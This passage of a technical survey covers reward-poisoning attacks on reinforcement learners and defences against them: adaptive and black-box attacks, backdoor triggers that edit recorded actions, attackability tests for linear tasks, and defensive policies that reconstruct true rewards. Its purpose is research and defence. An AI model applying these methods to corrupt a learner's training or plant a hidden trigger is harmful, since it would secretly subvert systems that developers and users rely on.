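Ma and colleagues found the same factors, (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2, for logged rewards. With γ = 0.9, the limit on reward changes that guarantees an attack can succeed is 19 times the limit that guarantees it fails against the same target. In the thermostat task both states have a gap of 0.9, so "always on" is guaranteed safe if the attacker can change each reward by less than 0.045, and the attacker can always achieve "always off" if the limit is above 0.855. In fact, adding B to the rewards for "off" and subtracting B from those for "on" is enough once 2B exceeds 0.9, or B exceeds 0.45. For one class of tasks, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact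 test instead of such bounds.

Zhang and colleagues suggest defending the learner by designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ by a wide margin. This helps only if the gaps grow relative to the normal size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but an attacker who only has to avoid looking unusual could then make changes ten times as large.

### Why it helps to watch the learner

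A non-adaptive attack chooses each reward change using only the current state, action and next state, so the learner in effect trains on a fixed false reward function. An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current table of value estimates.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a row of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The target policy differs only in the leftmost state, where the learner should walk into the wall. The learner has to reach that state to learn this, but the target policy sends it right from every other state. If it explores on 10% of steps, it goes left by chance on 5% of all steps. From a start next to the goal, it needs 20 steps on average to reach the next state to the left, another 400 to get one further, and another 7,620 for the one after that. The wait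 grows exponentially with the length of the row, by a factor of about 19 for each additional state.

An attacker who can see the table doesn't have to wait. The Fast Adaptive Attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed by hand, begins with the target state farthest from the start and temporarily teaches the learner a route to it. In the row of five, the attack makes going left look attractive until the learner reaches the wall, teaches it to stay there, and then works back towards the goal, replacing the temporary lessons with the target actions. Starting with the farthest state matters because if the attacker taught the second state from the left first, the learner would turn right there and never reach the wall.

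Seeing the table also lets the attacker choose how much to change each reward. It calculates how the entry for the learner's latest action will be updated, then changes the reward just enough to move that action to the top of the ranking, or below the action the attacker wants. If the learner doesn't explore, making it prefer the attacker's chosen action in a state takes at most as many visits to that state as there are alternative actions.

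On the five-state row, the certified thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132. A non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The figure was 30.4 for the Fast Adaptive Attack with a limit of 1, and 13 for the best adaptive attack Zhang and colleagues found. The limits differ, but raising the limit improved non-adaptive attacks only slightly. When every attack had a limit of 2 and the row varied from 3 to 12 states, the number of off-target steps grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones.

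The proof that the adaptive attack's cost is polynomial in the number of states requires a large enough limit and few target states. The number of target states matters because each additional one multiplies the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, which is 20 in this example. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. The learner in these experiments also had a learning rate α of 0.9, so one reward nearly overwrote what it had learned. The change needed to reverse a ranking in one visit is proportional to 1/α, so a slower learner would be harder to manipulate.

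### The attacker's own decision process

Better attacks than the Fast Adaptive Attack may exist, and finding them is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's state consists of the learner's position, action, reward and table. Its action is the change δ, and it does better the closer the table comes to the target. Zhang and colleagues applied TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to this problem. Starting from scratch, TD3 did not teach the learner all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely reached the remote target states by chance. When they started it from the Fast Adaptive Attack, it found improvements. On a ten-by-ten grid, it forced one target policy in about 500 steps instead of 1,000.

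McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) generalize this view in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. In each step, an attacker may be able to change the environment's state, the victim's observation, the action sent to the environment and the reward sent back. The paper treats each of these four chances to interfere as one step of a new "meta-MDP", whose state records what has happened so far in the current step of the original task. The attacker's reward can be the negative of the victim's reward, or 1 whenever the victim takes the target action. Because each original step becomes four attacker steps, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4).

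Any standard planning algorithm can then compute the best attack. If rewards take finitely many values, this can be done in time polynomial in the size of the original task. An attacker who doesn't know the task or the victim's policy can learn the attack by interacting with both.

This efficiency depends on the victim following a fixed policy, or one that looks back over a limited history. If a fixed policy responds only to what the victim observes, changing the rewards lowers the victim's score but doesn't change its behaviour, so an attacker can use rewards to teach a behaviour only if the victim's policy depends on past rewards. A learner's policy may depend on everything it has experienced, and a table of its responses to every possible history grows exponentially with the length of training. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tracking the learner's Q-table instead of its history. Their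 attacker then has infinitely many possible states, and TD3 is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker chooses the best response. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, but the problem is tractable in several settings where the victim sees the true state and the attacker cannot falsify what it sees. In their example, a victim crosses a ten-by-ten grid with lava cells, and the attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corners. The usual best route earns 3 without an attack, −100 if the attacker falsifies the victim's view of its position, and −160 if the attacker overrides the victim's actions. A policy that passes between the corners still earns 3 under attack.

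### Unknown learners in an unknown environment

A seller who wants to push a product up a shopping site's ranking can post fake purchases, but knows neither the ranking algorithm nor the market. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker in this position. It faces L learners, one after another, each of which interacts with the same environment for T steps. The attacker sees only states, actions and rewards. Its cost is

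$$\mathrm{Cost}(T,L) = \frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big|r_t^{(l)} - \hat r_t^{(l)}\big| + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[a_t^{(l)} \neq \pi_\dagger(s_t^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

so it pays for the size of every change and an extra λ for every step on which a learner departs from the target policy.

An attacker with full knowledge only needs to reduce the rewards of non-target actions by the amount χ defined above for planners. A learner that improves with experience takes those actions less and less often, so the attacker's average change to the rewards per step tends to zero as T grows, and it is smaller for better learners.

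An attacker who does not know the environment must first learn it. Rakhsha and colleagues propose a scheme, U2, that uses the first few learners to do this. It replaces each reward these learners receive with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but the learner does not know this. A learner that is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy must therefore try each action often enough to rule out that it is better than the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

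After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are still consistent with the data. It stops exploring when the remaining uncertainty would raise its cost on any step by no more than a chosen amount m. For the other learners, it makes the reward cuts large enough to enforce the target policy in every environment that remains plausible. With high probability, the total cost satisfies

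$$\mathrm{Cost}(T,L)\ \le\ \frac{k_0}{L}\,c \;+\; \big(\chi_{\max} + \lambda + m\big)\,\frac{N(T)}{T}$$

Here $k_0$ bounds the number of learners used for exploration, c depends mainly on the size and noise of the rewards and on λ, $\chi_{\max}$ is the largest cut that a fully informed attacker would make, and N(T) bounds the number of clearly suboptimal actions per learner. Since $k_0$ grows only logarithmically with L, the exploration cost per learner approaches zero as the number of learners grows. The second term also approaches zero as T grows, because N(T) grows more slowly than T, and it exceeds the fully informed attacker's bound by only m·N(T)/T.

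The guarantee is asymptotic, and $k_0$ rises steeply if some state is rarely visited. Every policy must also visit every state, and the learners' errors must be small relative to how often the rarest state is visited. The coin flips are also easy to notice, because the first learners receive rewards unrelated to their task. The cost function measures the size of these changes but not the risk of detection. Rakhsha and colleagues show that an attacker who has already watched other learners can skip the coin-flip phase. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li and Zhang (2024) consider an attacker who can alter transitions as well as rewards, and who estimates from samples how each alteration affects the learner.

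### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network to handle tasks with continuous states and actions. An attacker can no longer solve for the best change state by state. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) showed in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a crude rule can still do great damage. In their "action evasion" attack, the attacker generates a random policy and penalises the learner whenever its action is close to the one that policy would take. The learner comes to avoid those actions, including, in some states, the ones it needs. It then stops triggering the penalties, so the attacker seldom has to intervene.

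They tested their attacks on eight simulated tasks and six learning algorithms. In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to hop over 600,000 steps. The attacker could change a reward by up to 25, although the best policies earn only about 4 per step. The table gives the average score, over ten runs, of the best policy that each of two algorithms learned at any point:

| Share of steps corrupted | SAC, random timing | SAC, action evasion | TD3, random timing | TD3, action evasion |
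|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,496 | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,524 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 3,482 | 159 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 3,021 | 23 |

Changing rewards at random moments had little effect, as did reversing the sign of 1% of them, which left TD3 with a score of 3,157 and SAC with 3,521. Tests that use only such attacks can therefore make an algorithm look robust when it isn't. But action evasion failed on a simulated moon landing with one algorithm, and in other tasks a rival method that penalised every action except those near a random policy did better.

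That work aimed only to lower performance, whereas Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made learners adopt policies chosen by the attacker. The attack subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the learner's action and the target action. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards, the transitions or the algorithm. The main tests used MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, with a largest penalty of 3, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a largest penalty of 50. The target policies were random, medium-skill or expert.

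With a sufficient penalty, the learners' actions came close to the target actions, even in tests that set a fixed limit on the total corruption. By the time the attacker reached that limit, the learner rarely tried other actions, so it was slow to gather the honest rewards that would correct it. An attack that also added a bonus for target actions reached the limit early, and every honest reward after that contradicted what the learner had learned from the attack. Xu and Singh call their attack black-box, but they obtained the middling and expert targets by training agents in the same environment, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

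### Fixed datasets

Deep learners that train on a fixed dataset are harder to mislead in one respect, because the attacker can't keep them from seeing the good behaviour already in the data. Most of these algorithms are also deliberately pessimistic and prefer policies that the dataset covers well. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents an attack on such learners. The attacker trains a bad policy on the same data with all rewards reversed. It also trains several good policies in turn, lowering the rewards for actions close to those of earlier good policies so that each new one has to differ. In the victim's dataset, the attacker then raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's and lowers them for actions close to the good policies'.

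The attacker could change the rewards by as much in total as reversing a random 30% of them would. Across six pairings of a dataset with an algorithm, the sum of the scores fell from 488.4 to 331.4, compared with 414.3 for the random reversal itself. The score on one walking task fell from 80.2 to 31.9, but the score on one running task fell only from 91.0 to 76.2, and in two of the six pairings a simpler attack did more damage. One learning algorithm, AWAC, was much more robust than three others trained on the same poisoned data. The attacker needs the full dataset and enough computing power to train its own policies. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes an attack on datasets used to train cooperating teams of agents.

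### Keeping the rewards in range

The attacks on online deep learners have an obvious weakness because their poisoned rewards can fall outside the environment's normal range. Every true reward in MountainCar is −1, so a penalty of 3 produces a −4 that a simple range check would catch. Many implementations also clip rewards to a fixed interval, which would weaken the penalty even if nobody noticed it.

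Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this affects backdoor attacks. Earlier attacks gave the learner a fixed bonus for taking an action the attacker had chosen whenever a planted pattern, the trigger, appeared. *SleeperNets* (2024) argued that fixed bonuses often fail because they don't adapt to the state, so it adjusted the reward to each state. On the Atari game Q*bert, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, both kinds of attack produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

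A small example shows why they need such values. Suppose one action ends the episode with no reward, and another leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, worth 9 when discounted at γ = 0.9. A backdoor attacker changes rewards only on steps that carry the trigger, because the agent must still behave normally on the others. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can give at most 1 for ending the episode, so the agent will keep choosing the action worth 9. Forcing the agent to try ending the episode more often doesn't help, because that doesn't change the action's value.

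Rathbun and colleagues got round the limit by altering the recorded actions as well. After an episode, their attack picks steps that led to high returns, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation, and replaces the agent's action with the target action. The agent credits the target action with the good outcome. In tests on Atari games, network defence, simplified driving and navigation, the attack kept every reward in its natural range, succeeded 100% of the time in multiple environments, and barely affected the agent's normal performance. A range check on rewards therefore hinders an attacker who can change only rewards, but it does not stop one who can also edit the training record.

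## Which tasks can be attacked cheaply and which cannot

An attack that only penalises departures from the target policy requires less and less tampering per step as the learner improves, but some target policies require the attacker to keep tampering throughout training. Which case applies depends partly on the task, and for one broad class of tasks it can be calculated in advance.

### Regret and the meaning of "cheap"

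The definition of a cheap attack uses regret, the reward a learner would have collected by following the best policy from the start minus the reward it did collect. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of training episodes T, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. For many standard algorithms, regret grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants, such a learner has a total regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes and 1,000 over a million, which is 0.01 and 0.001 per episode.

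*When Can You Poison Rewards?* calls a task attackable, for a given target policy, if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the sum of all changes to the rewards grows more slowly than T, the number of episodes. Both conditions must hold with high probability once training is long enough.

A task counts as attackable only if cheap attacks can mislead every no-regret learner, so it is unattackable if even one such learner withstands them all. The paper calls unattackable tasks intrinsically robust, but other learners may still be easy to mislead in them.

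The distinction between tasks that can be attacked with little tampering and those that cannot comes from research on bandits, which are tasks where the learner repeatedly chooses from a set of actions and its choices don't affect what happens next. If the actions are unrelated, the attacker can always succeed with little tampering by lowering the rewards of every action except the one they want the learner to choose. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) showed that this can fail when the actions share features, because a false reward for one action also changes the learner's estimates for the others.

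### A test for tasks with shared features

The 2026 paper extends this result to linear MDPs, in which every state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of d numbers. The expected reward at step h of an episode is the dot product φ(s,a)·θ_h, where θ_h is a parameter vector the learner must estimate. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features, so the Q-values are too. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which every pair has its own feature.

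To test whether a target policy is attackable, the attacker looks for false parameters θ† that make ε as large as possible under three constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ &\ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon && \text{for every } a \neq \pi_\dagger(s) \\
\phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top \theta^\dagger_h \ &=\ \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h \\
\|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2 \ &\le\ \sqrt{d}
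\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply at each step h to every state that the target policy can reach at that step. The first makes the target action look better than each alternative by at least ε. The second leaves the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing while the learner follows that policy. The third puts the same size limit on the false parameters as on the true ones.

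As with a reward table, the margins are linear in the unknowns, and the size limit makes the problem a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. According to the paper's main theorem, the task is attackable if and only if ε\*, the largest possible ε, is positive.

For example, suppose a task has one step and two features, and the true parameter is (0.8, 0). The best action has features (1, 0) and earns 0.8, while the target action has features (0.5, 0) and earns 0.4. To keep the target action's reward at 0.4, the attacker has to leave the parameter's first component at 0.8, so the best action still appears to earn 0.8. ε\* is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and no cheap attack exists.

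If the target action has features (0.5, 0.5) instead, it still earns 0.4, but the attacker only has to keep the sum of the two parameters at 0.8. Under the false parameter (0, 0.8), the target appears to earn 0.4 and its rival 0, a margin of 0.4. If the attacker can also make the rival's reward negative, the size limit allows a margin of about 0.92.

A target can also be safe because any change that makes one rival look worse makes another look better. Wang and colleagues give an example with a target action whose features are (0, 1) and two rivals with features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true parameter is (1, 1), so the three actions earn 1, 3 and 1. Leaving the target's reward unchanged fixes the second parameter at 1. Changing the first parameter then lowers one rival's apparent reward and raises the other's by the same amount. The two always add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, which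 is above the target's 1. Without the third action, the false parameter (−2, 1) would work, since it cuts the best action's apparent reward to 0.

The result applies only to the exact target policy. An attacker who would accept any of several actions in each state can search over all the acceptable policies in one optimization program, provided that those policies visit the same states. The attacker may then succeed even if the attack on the original target fails.

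### Why a positive optimum makes the attack cheap

The attacker changes the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, replacing it with the one that θ† implies. The true rewards for following the target policy already agree with θ†, so the learner trains on a consistent false task in which that policy is best by at least ε\*. Each departure adds at least ε\* to the learner's regret in the false task, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by ε\*.

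In the one-step example with a margin of 0.4, a learner whose regret is 100 after 10,000 steps has chosen the rival at most 250 times. The attacker changed the rival's reward from 0.8 to 0 each time, so its changes total at most 200, or 0.02 per step. If the regret is 1,000 after a million steps, the changes total at most 2,000, or 0.002 per step.

If the target instead has features (0.5, 0), the rival's first feature is twice as large, so the target can look better only if the first parameter is negative. The attacker would have to lower the target's reward from 0.4 to below zero on nearly every step, a total change of more than 4,000 over 10,000 steps.

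The definition, however, depends only on how the total change to the rewards grows, not on its size. If the true parameter were (0.02, 0), the same attack would need to change each reward by only a little more than 0.01. The task would still count as unattackable, but the total change might be trivial in a short training run.

### Why a negative optimum rules it out

The proof in the other direction is for one learner, LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by linear regression and adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate. LinUCB, which Wang and colleagues analyse, is its bandit counterpart.

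Suppose an attack whose total tampering is of smaller order than T made LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The learner would see the target's rewards on the order of T times, so the tampering would average out and its estimates for the target's actions would approach their untampered values. The uncertainty bonus on those actions would shrink to zero. Yet the learner must rate them at least as highly as the alternatives, or it would stop choosing them. Its estimates would then satisfy the program's constraints with an ε of at least 0, which is impossible if ε\* is negative.

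This argument does not cover an ε\* of exactly zero. In that case, the 2026 paper rules out only the attacks that the program describes, which use a fixed false reward function and never change the target's rewards. Wang and colleagues settled the zero case for linear bandits by proving that the bonus on rarely tried actions stays larger than the bonus on the target.

The proof also uses a slightly modified version of LSVI-UCB. The standard algorithm's regression has a constant penalty on large parameters, but in the proof this penalty grows as the square root of the number of episodes, which keeps the learner's estimates within the program's size limit. The modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner, with regret growing as T^{3/4}.

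One learner's resistance doesn't protect the others. In a bandit, a learner that ignores the features and treats the actions as unrelated is also no-regret. In the (0.5, 0) example, an attacker could mislead it with little corruption by reporting a reward of 0.3 whenever it tries the best action. LinUCB resists because it assumes that the best action earns twice as much as the target, and it has seen the target earn 0.4 thousands of times. So "intrinsic" robustness comes partly from the learner's correct assumption about how the rewards are related.

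### When a limited range of rewards protects the learner

A task can resist attack even when no two actions share features, if the rewards must stay within a fixed range. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states and two steps per episode, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. In each state the learner can stay or switch to the other. Switching always earns 1, while staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second.

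The attacker wants the learner always to stay. From the first state, that policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A learner that switches and then stays earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to zero. The attacker can't lower the 0.6 without tampering with the reward for staying in the second state. Staying there is also part of the target policy, so the attacker would have to tamper with that reward in every episode.

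The 2026 paper treats this as a special case of its theorem, with an ε\* of −0.1 (0.5 − 0.6). That figure depends on the ban on negative rewards. The program's size limit alone would allow a reward of −1 for switching, and the attack would then succeed easily. The ban, which is the third constraint, can therefore determine whether an attack is feasible, so it should match what the learner would really accept. When a cap on each reward change replaces the ban, the paper recovers the feasibility threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for Q-learning.

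Rangi and colleagues prove that if rewards can take any value, an attacker can impose any target policy on a learner whose regret grows as √T, and the total change to the rewards also grows roughly as √T. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment. It estimates the rewards during training, and because it never learns the transitions, it lowers the reward of every non-target action enough to cover the worst case.

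An attacker limited to rewards between 0 and 1 can succeed with the same amount of tampering if it also overrides actions. Whenever the learner tries a non-target action, the attacker makes it take the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Overriding actions alone isn't enough. In the two-state example, a learner who tries to switch would then get the same 0.25 as one who stays, so switching would look no worse than staying.

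### Learners that choose combinations

The range of rewards matters again when each choice is a combination of items, such as the road links that make up a route. In *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) study learners that see the outcome of each item they pick. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of items, so an attack that needs little tampering with the rewards in the long run might take impossibly long to work. They therefore count a task as attackable only if the attack works within a training time polynomial in the number of items.

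One test of whether a task can be attacked gives the worst possible outcome to every item outside the target combination, leaves the outcomes of the target's own items unchanged, and checks whether the target is now the best choice. If the target is strictly best, the task is attackable, and if another combination is strictly better, some learner will resist the attack. The test doesn't cover ties, because the result then depends on how the learner breaks them.

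Some kinds of task are never resistant. One is choosing a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every point in a network without forming a loop. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so replacing a link at its true cost with one at the maximum cost never lowers the tree's total cost. But routes can differ in length. If a link can cost at most 1, an attacker can't make a two-link route appear to cost more than 2, so a target route of four separate links that cost 0.7 each, or 2.8 in total, will always look worse.

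Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,892 points from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For randomly drawn target routes, the attack cost levelled off and the learner kept choosing the target. For another 100 target routes, built to be unattackable according to their theory, the cost rose steadily and the number of times the learner chose the target barely grew.

### Attackers who do not know the task

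All these tests use the true parameters, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Wang and colleagues' attack on linear bandits first feeds the learner rewards from an invented task in which the target is the best action, so that it can observe the target's true rewards. In the second phase, it solves the program with its estimate of the parameters and attacks if ε\* is positive. The total change it makes to the rewards grows as T^{3/4} against LinUCB and as T^{4/5} against an algorithm built to tolerate corrupted rewards. They concede that a learner that checks for sudden changes in its rewards could notice the switch between phases.

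The 2026 paper has a similar two-phase attack for linear MDPs, also with a cost of T^{3/4}, but its guarantee needs more assumptions. The learner must be of a particular type that builds a model of the environment, and there must be a bound on how it handles the change of phase. If the calculation in either phase fails, the attack returns "non-attackable", which means only that this construction did not work.

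In extreme cases, an attacker's ignorance can protect the learner. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a task in which the attacker would accept any of n pairs of items, but only one pair is good enough to beat a safe option whose reward the attacker can't change. An attacker who knows the right pair can succeed with little manipulation, but one who doesn't must get the learner to try the pairs in turn. Another option combines one item from every pair, so the attacker has to make each of those items look worthless except when the learner is trying its pair. Making an item look good again takes many more observations each time, so the total manipulation needed grows exponentially with n.

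They conclude that attacks on combinatorial learners may be extremely difficult in practice. This seems too strong, since they designed the task to be hard. Their own results show that spanning trees and ranked lists of recommendations are mostly attackable even by someone who knows nothing about the rewards, because an attacker can make every item outside the target look bad without knowing them.

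### Tests on learned features

Few real tasks are linear in features known beforehand. To try the test on simulated control tasks, the 2026 paper used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. CTRL finds different features each time it runs, so the same task can come out attackable in one run and robust in another. For each of four tasks, the researchers collected 100 attackable versions and 100 robust ones, then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

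They judged the results in two ways. The first was whether the total reward change stayed below a straight line fitted to the start of training. The second was whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. In HalfCheetah, the target was to run backwards. In MountainCar it was to head for the wrong hill, in Pendulum to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright, and in FrozenLake, a small grid, to miss the goal. The table gives the share of versions in which the outcome matched the prediction:

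| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted this attack's success well, but the evidence for robustness is weaker. In 7% to 12% of the versions labelled robust, the learner still learned the behaviour the attacker wanted. The researchers also used only their own white-box attack here, which relies on the program's solution, so a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

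The label also applies only to the task as represented by the learned features, and the paper acknowledges that there may be no guarantee for the original non-linear task. A learner with other features, or none, might be easy to mislead in the same simulator. Some versions may also have been robust because their features were too crude for any rewards to make the target policy look best. Such crude features would stop the attacker, but they might also stop the learner from finding good policies.

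Errors in the inputs can change the verdict too. The researchers generated linear tasks with 20 states and 5 actions and added noise to the program's inputs. Noise in the reward parameters rarely mattered when ε\* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. Between those values, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transitions never reversed a verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. In a realistic task, the features are estimates and so contain some error.

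## Working back from poisoned rewards to the true ones

When rewards have no fixed range and no shared features, an attacker can make almost any policy look best. But an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern in them, and Banihashem and colleagues use that pattern to limit the damage. Their learner is given the poisoned rewards and the transitions, and can identify the target policy because it is the only optimal policy under the poisoned rewards. It works out which true rewards could have produced the poisoned ones under such an attack, then picks the policy whose worst score across those candidates is highest.

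### The two-action example from the defender's side

In the earlier example, the attacker turned true rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 into 0.75 and 0.85, with a margin of 0.1. Suppose the defender knows the margin and that the attacker minimises the Euclidean norm of the change. Such an attacker lowers the first reward and raises the second by the same amount, x, so the true rewards must have been 0.75 + x and 0.85 − x for some x ≥ 0.

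If the learner takes the first action with probability p, its true score is

$$p\,(0.75 + x) + (1-p)(0.85 - x) = 0.85 - 0.1p + (2p-1)\,x$$

When p is below ½, the attacker can push this score as low as it likes by increasing x, since it has no fixed budget. When p is ½ or more, the worst case is x = 0, which gives 0.85 − 0.1p. The best choice is therefore p = ½, which earns the learner 0.8 whatever x is. An undefended learner earns 0.6, and the best policy earns 1.0.

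### Near-tied actions and the linear program

With many states, it helps to picture the attack geometrically. Each margin constraint is a flat wall in the space of possible rewards, and the attacker moves the true rewards to the nearest point that lies on the right side of every wall. The shortest way to a flat wall is perpendicular to it, and walls that the final point does not touch have no influence on the move. The poisoned rewards touch a wall when a neighbour of the target policy trails it by exactly ε. Call the state-action pairs where this happens near-tied, and their set N. The candidates for the true rewards are the points that the defender reaches by backing away from the touched walls:

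$$r = \hat r + \sum_{(s,a)\in N} \alpha_{s,a}\,\big(d^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - d^{\pi_\dagger}\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0$$

Banihashem and colleagues prove that this set contains exactly the reward functions consistent with a smallest attack. In the two-action example, there is one near-tied action, the bracket is (1, −1), and α is x.

A policy's score is its occupancy measure multiplied by the rewards, so its true score is

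$$\rho^\pi = \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \sum_{(s,a)\in N}\alpha_{s,a}\,\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi), \qquad \Gamma_{s,a}(\pi) = \big\langle d^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - d^{\pi_\dagger},\ d^\pi\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results. Γ is positive when the policy's occupancy measure overlaps more with the neighbour's than with the target's. A single negative Γ makes the worst case unboundedly bad, since α can be any size. If no Γ is negative, the worst case is α = 0, where the poisoned rewards are the true ones. The defender therefore solves

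$$\max_{d}\ \langle d, \hat r\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big\langle d^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - d^{\pi_\dagger},\ d\big\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } (s,a)\in N$$

over all occupancy measures d that some policy can produce. Linear equations describe that set, so this is a linear program. In each state, the defence policy $\pi_D$ takes each action in proportion to its entry in d. A solution always exists, because a policy that never takes the target's action has no overlap with the target and so satisfies every constraint.

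The defended policy $\pi_D$ is guaranteed to satisfy $\rho^{\pi_D} \ge \hat\rho^{\,\pi_D}$, so its return under the true rewards is at least its return under the poisoned ones. The learner can compute this guaranteed return before it acts, and no other policy has a higher one.

If actions don't affect the next state, the defender can simply choose with equal probability among the target action and those nearly tied with it in each state. Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with seven actions whose true rewards are 10, 4, 6, 3, 1, 5 and 9. The attacker wants the fourth action to appear best by a margin of 1. The smallest attack that achieves this lowers the 10 and the 9 to 7 and raises the 3 to 8. The defender mixes these three actions equally and earns an average of 22/3, or about 7.3, under either set of rewards, because the attack leaves their sum unchanged. This is about 2.7 less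 than the best action's true reward, compared with a loss of 7 without a defence.

### How much of the loss the defence removes

A floor on the score does not tell the learner whether it would have done better by following the target policy. The first version of the paper, from 2021, addresses this through the loss $\Delta^\pi$, the best policy's true score minus that of π. If $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_D) \ge \Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_\dagger)$ for every near-tied pair, then

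$$\Delta^{\pi_D} \le \max\Big\{\hat\Delta,\ \frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}\big(\Delta^{\pi_\dagger} + \epsilon\big) + \hat\Delta - \epsilon\Big\}$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the amount by which the defence policy trails the target under the poisoned rewards. The number ζ is the largest value, over all near-tied pairs and deterministic policies π, of Γ(π) − Γ(π_D) divided by Γ(π_D) − Γ(π†). In the two-action example, Γ is 1 for the first action, −1 for the second and 0 for the equal mixture, so ζ = 1. With $\hat\Delta$ = 0.05, the bound is ½ × 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the defender's loss.

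The condition holds whenever changing a single action barely alters where the agent goes. Let β be the largest change in the share of time spent in any state when the target policy changes one action, and μ the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that β ≤ μ² is enough, and that the factor in front of the target's loss is then at most (1 + 2β/μ²)/(2 + β/μ²). This bound is ½ when actions don't affect transitions and rises to 1, which is no improvement, at β = μ². The requirement is strict, since in a task with 100 states μ is at most 0.01 and β can't exceed 0.0001. The condition can also hold when β is larger than μ². Where it fails, some candidate rewards make the defended learner worse off than an undefended one by an arbitrarily large amount. The floor still holds for those rewards, but the target policy does much better.

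No defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. Suppose many actions have the same poisoned reward, just below the target's. The true reward of one of them is α higher than its poisoned reward, and the target's is α lower. A learner that follows the target loses about 2α. A learner that cannot tell which of the other actions is best can do little better than guess, so it loses nearly α.

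With only one rival, the learner has nothing to guess, and the mixture looks overcautious. In the two-action example, always taking the first action would give a floor of 0.75 instead of 0.8, but the learner would lose at most 0.1 relative to the best action under any candidate rewards, while the mixture's possible loss has no limit. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case score is only one possible objective and leave the others to future work.

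### What the defender must know about the attacker

The defender also has to know how the attacker measures the size of a change. The journal version of 2023 works through the possibilities:

| What the defender knows about the attacker's measure | Guaranteed floor? | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – |
| It is the Euclidean norm | Yes | Linear program |
| It is the sum of absolute changes | Yes | Convex program |
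| It is the largest single change | Not in every task | NP-hard |
| It is some p-norm with finite p | Yes | NP-hard |

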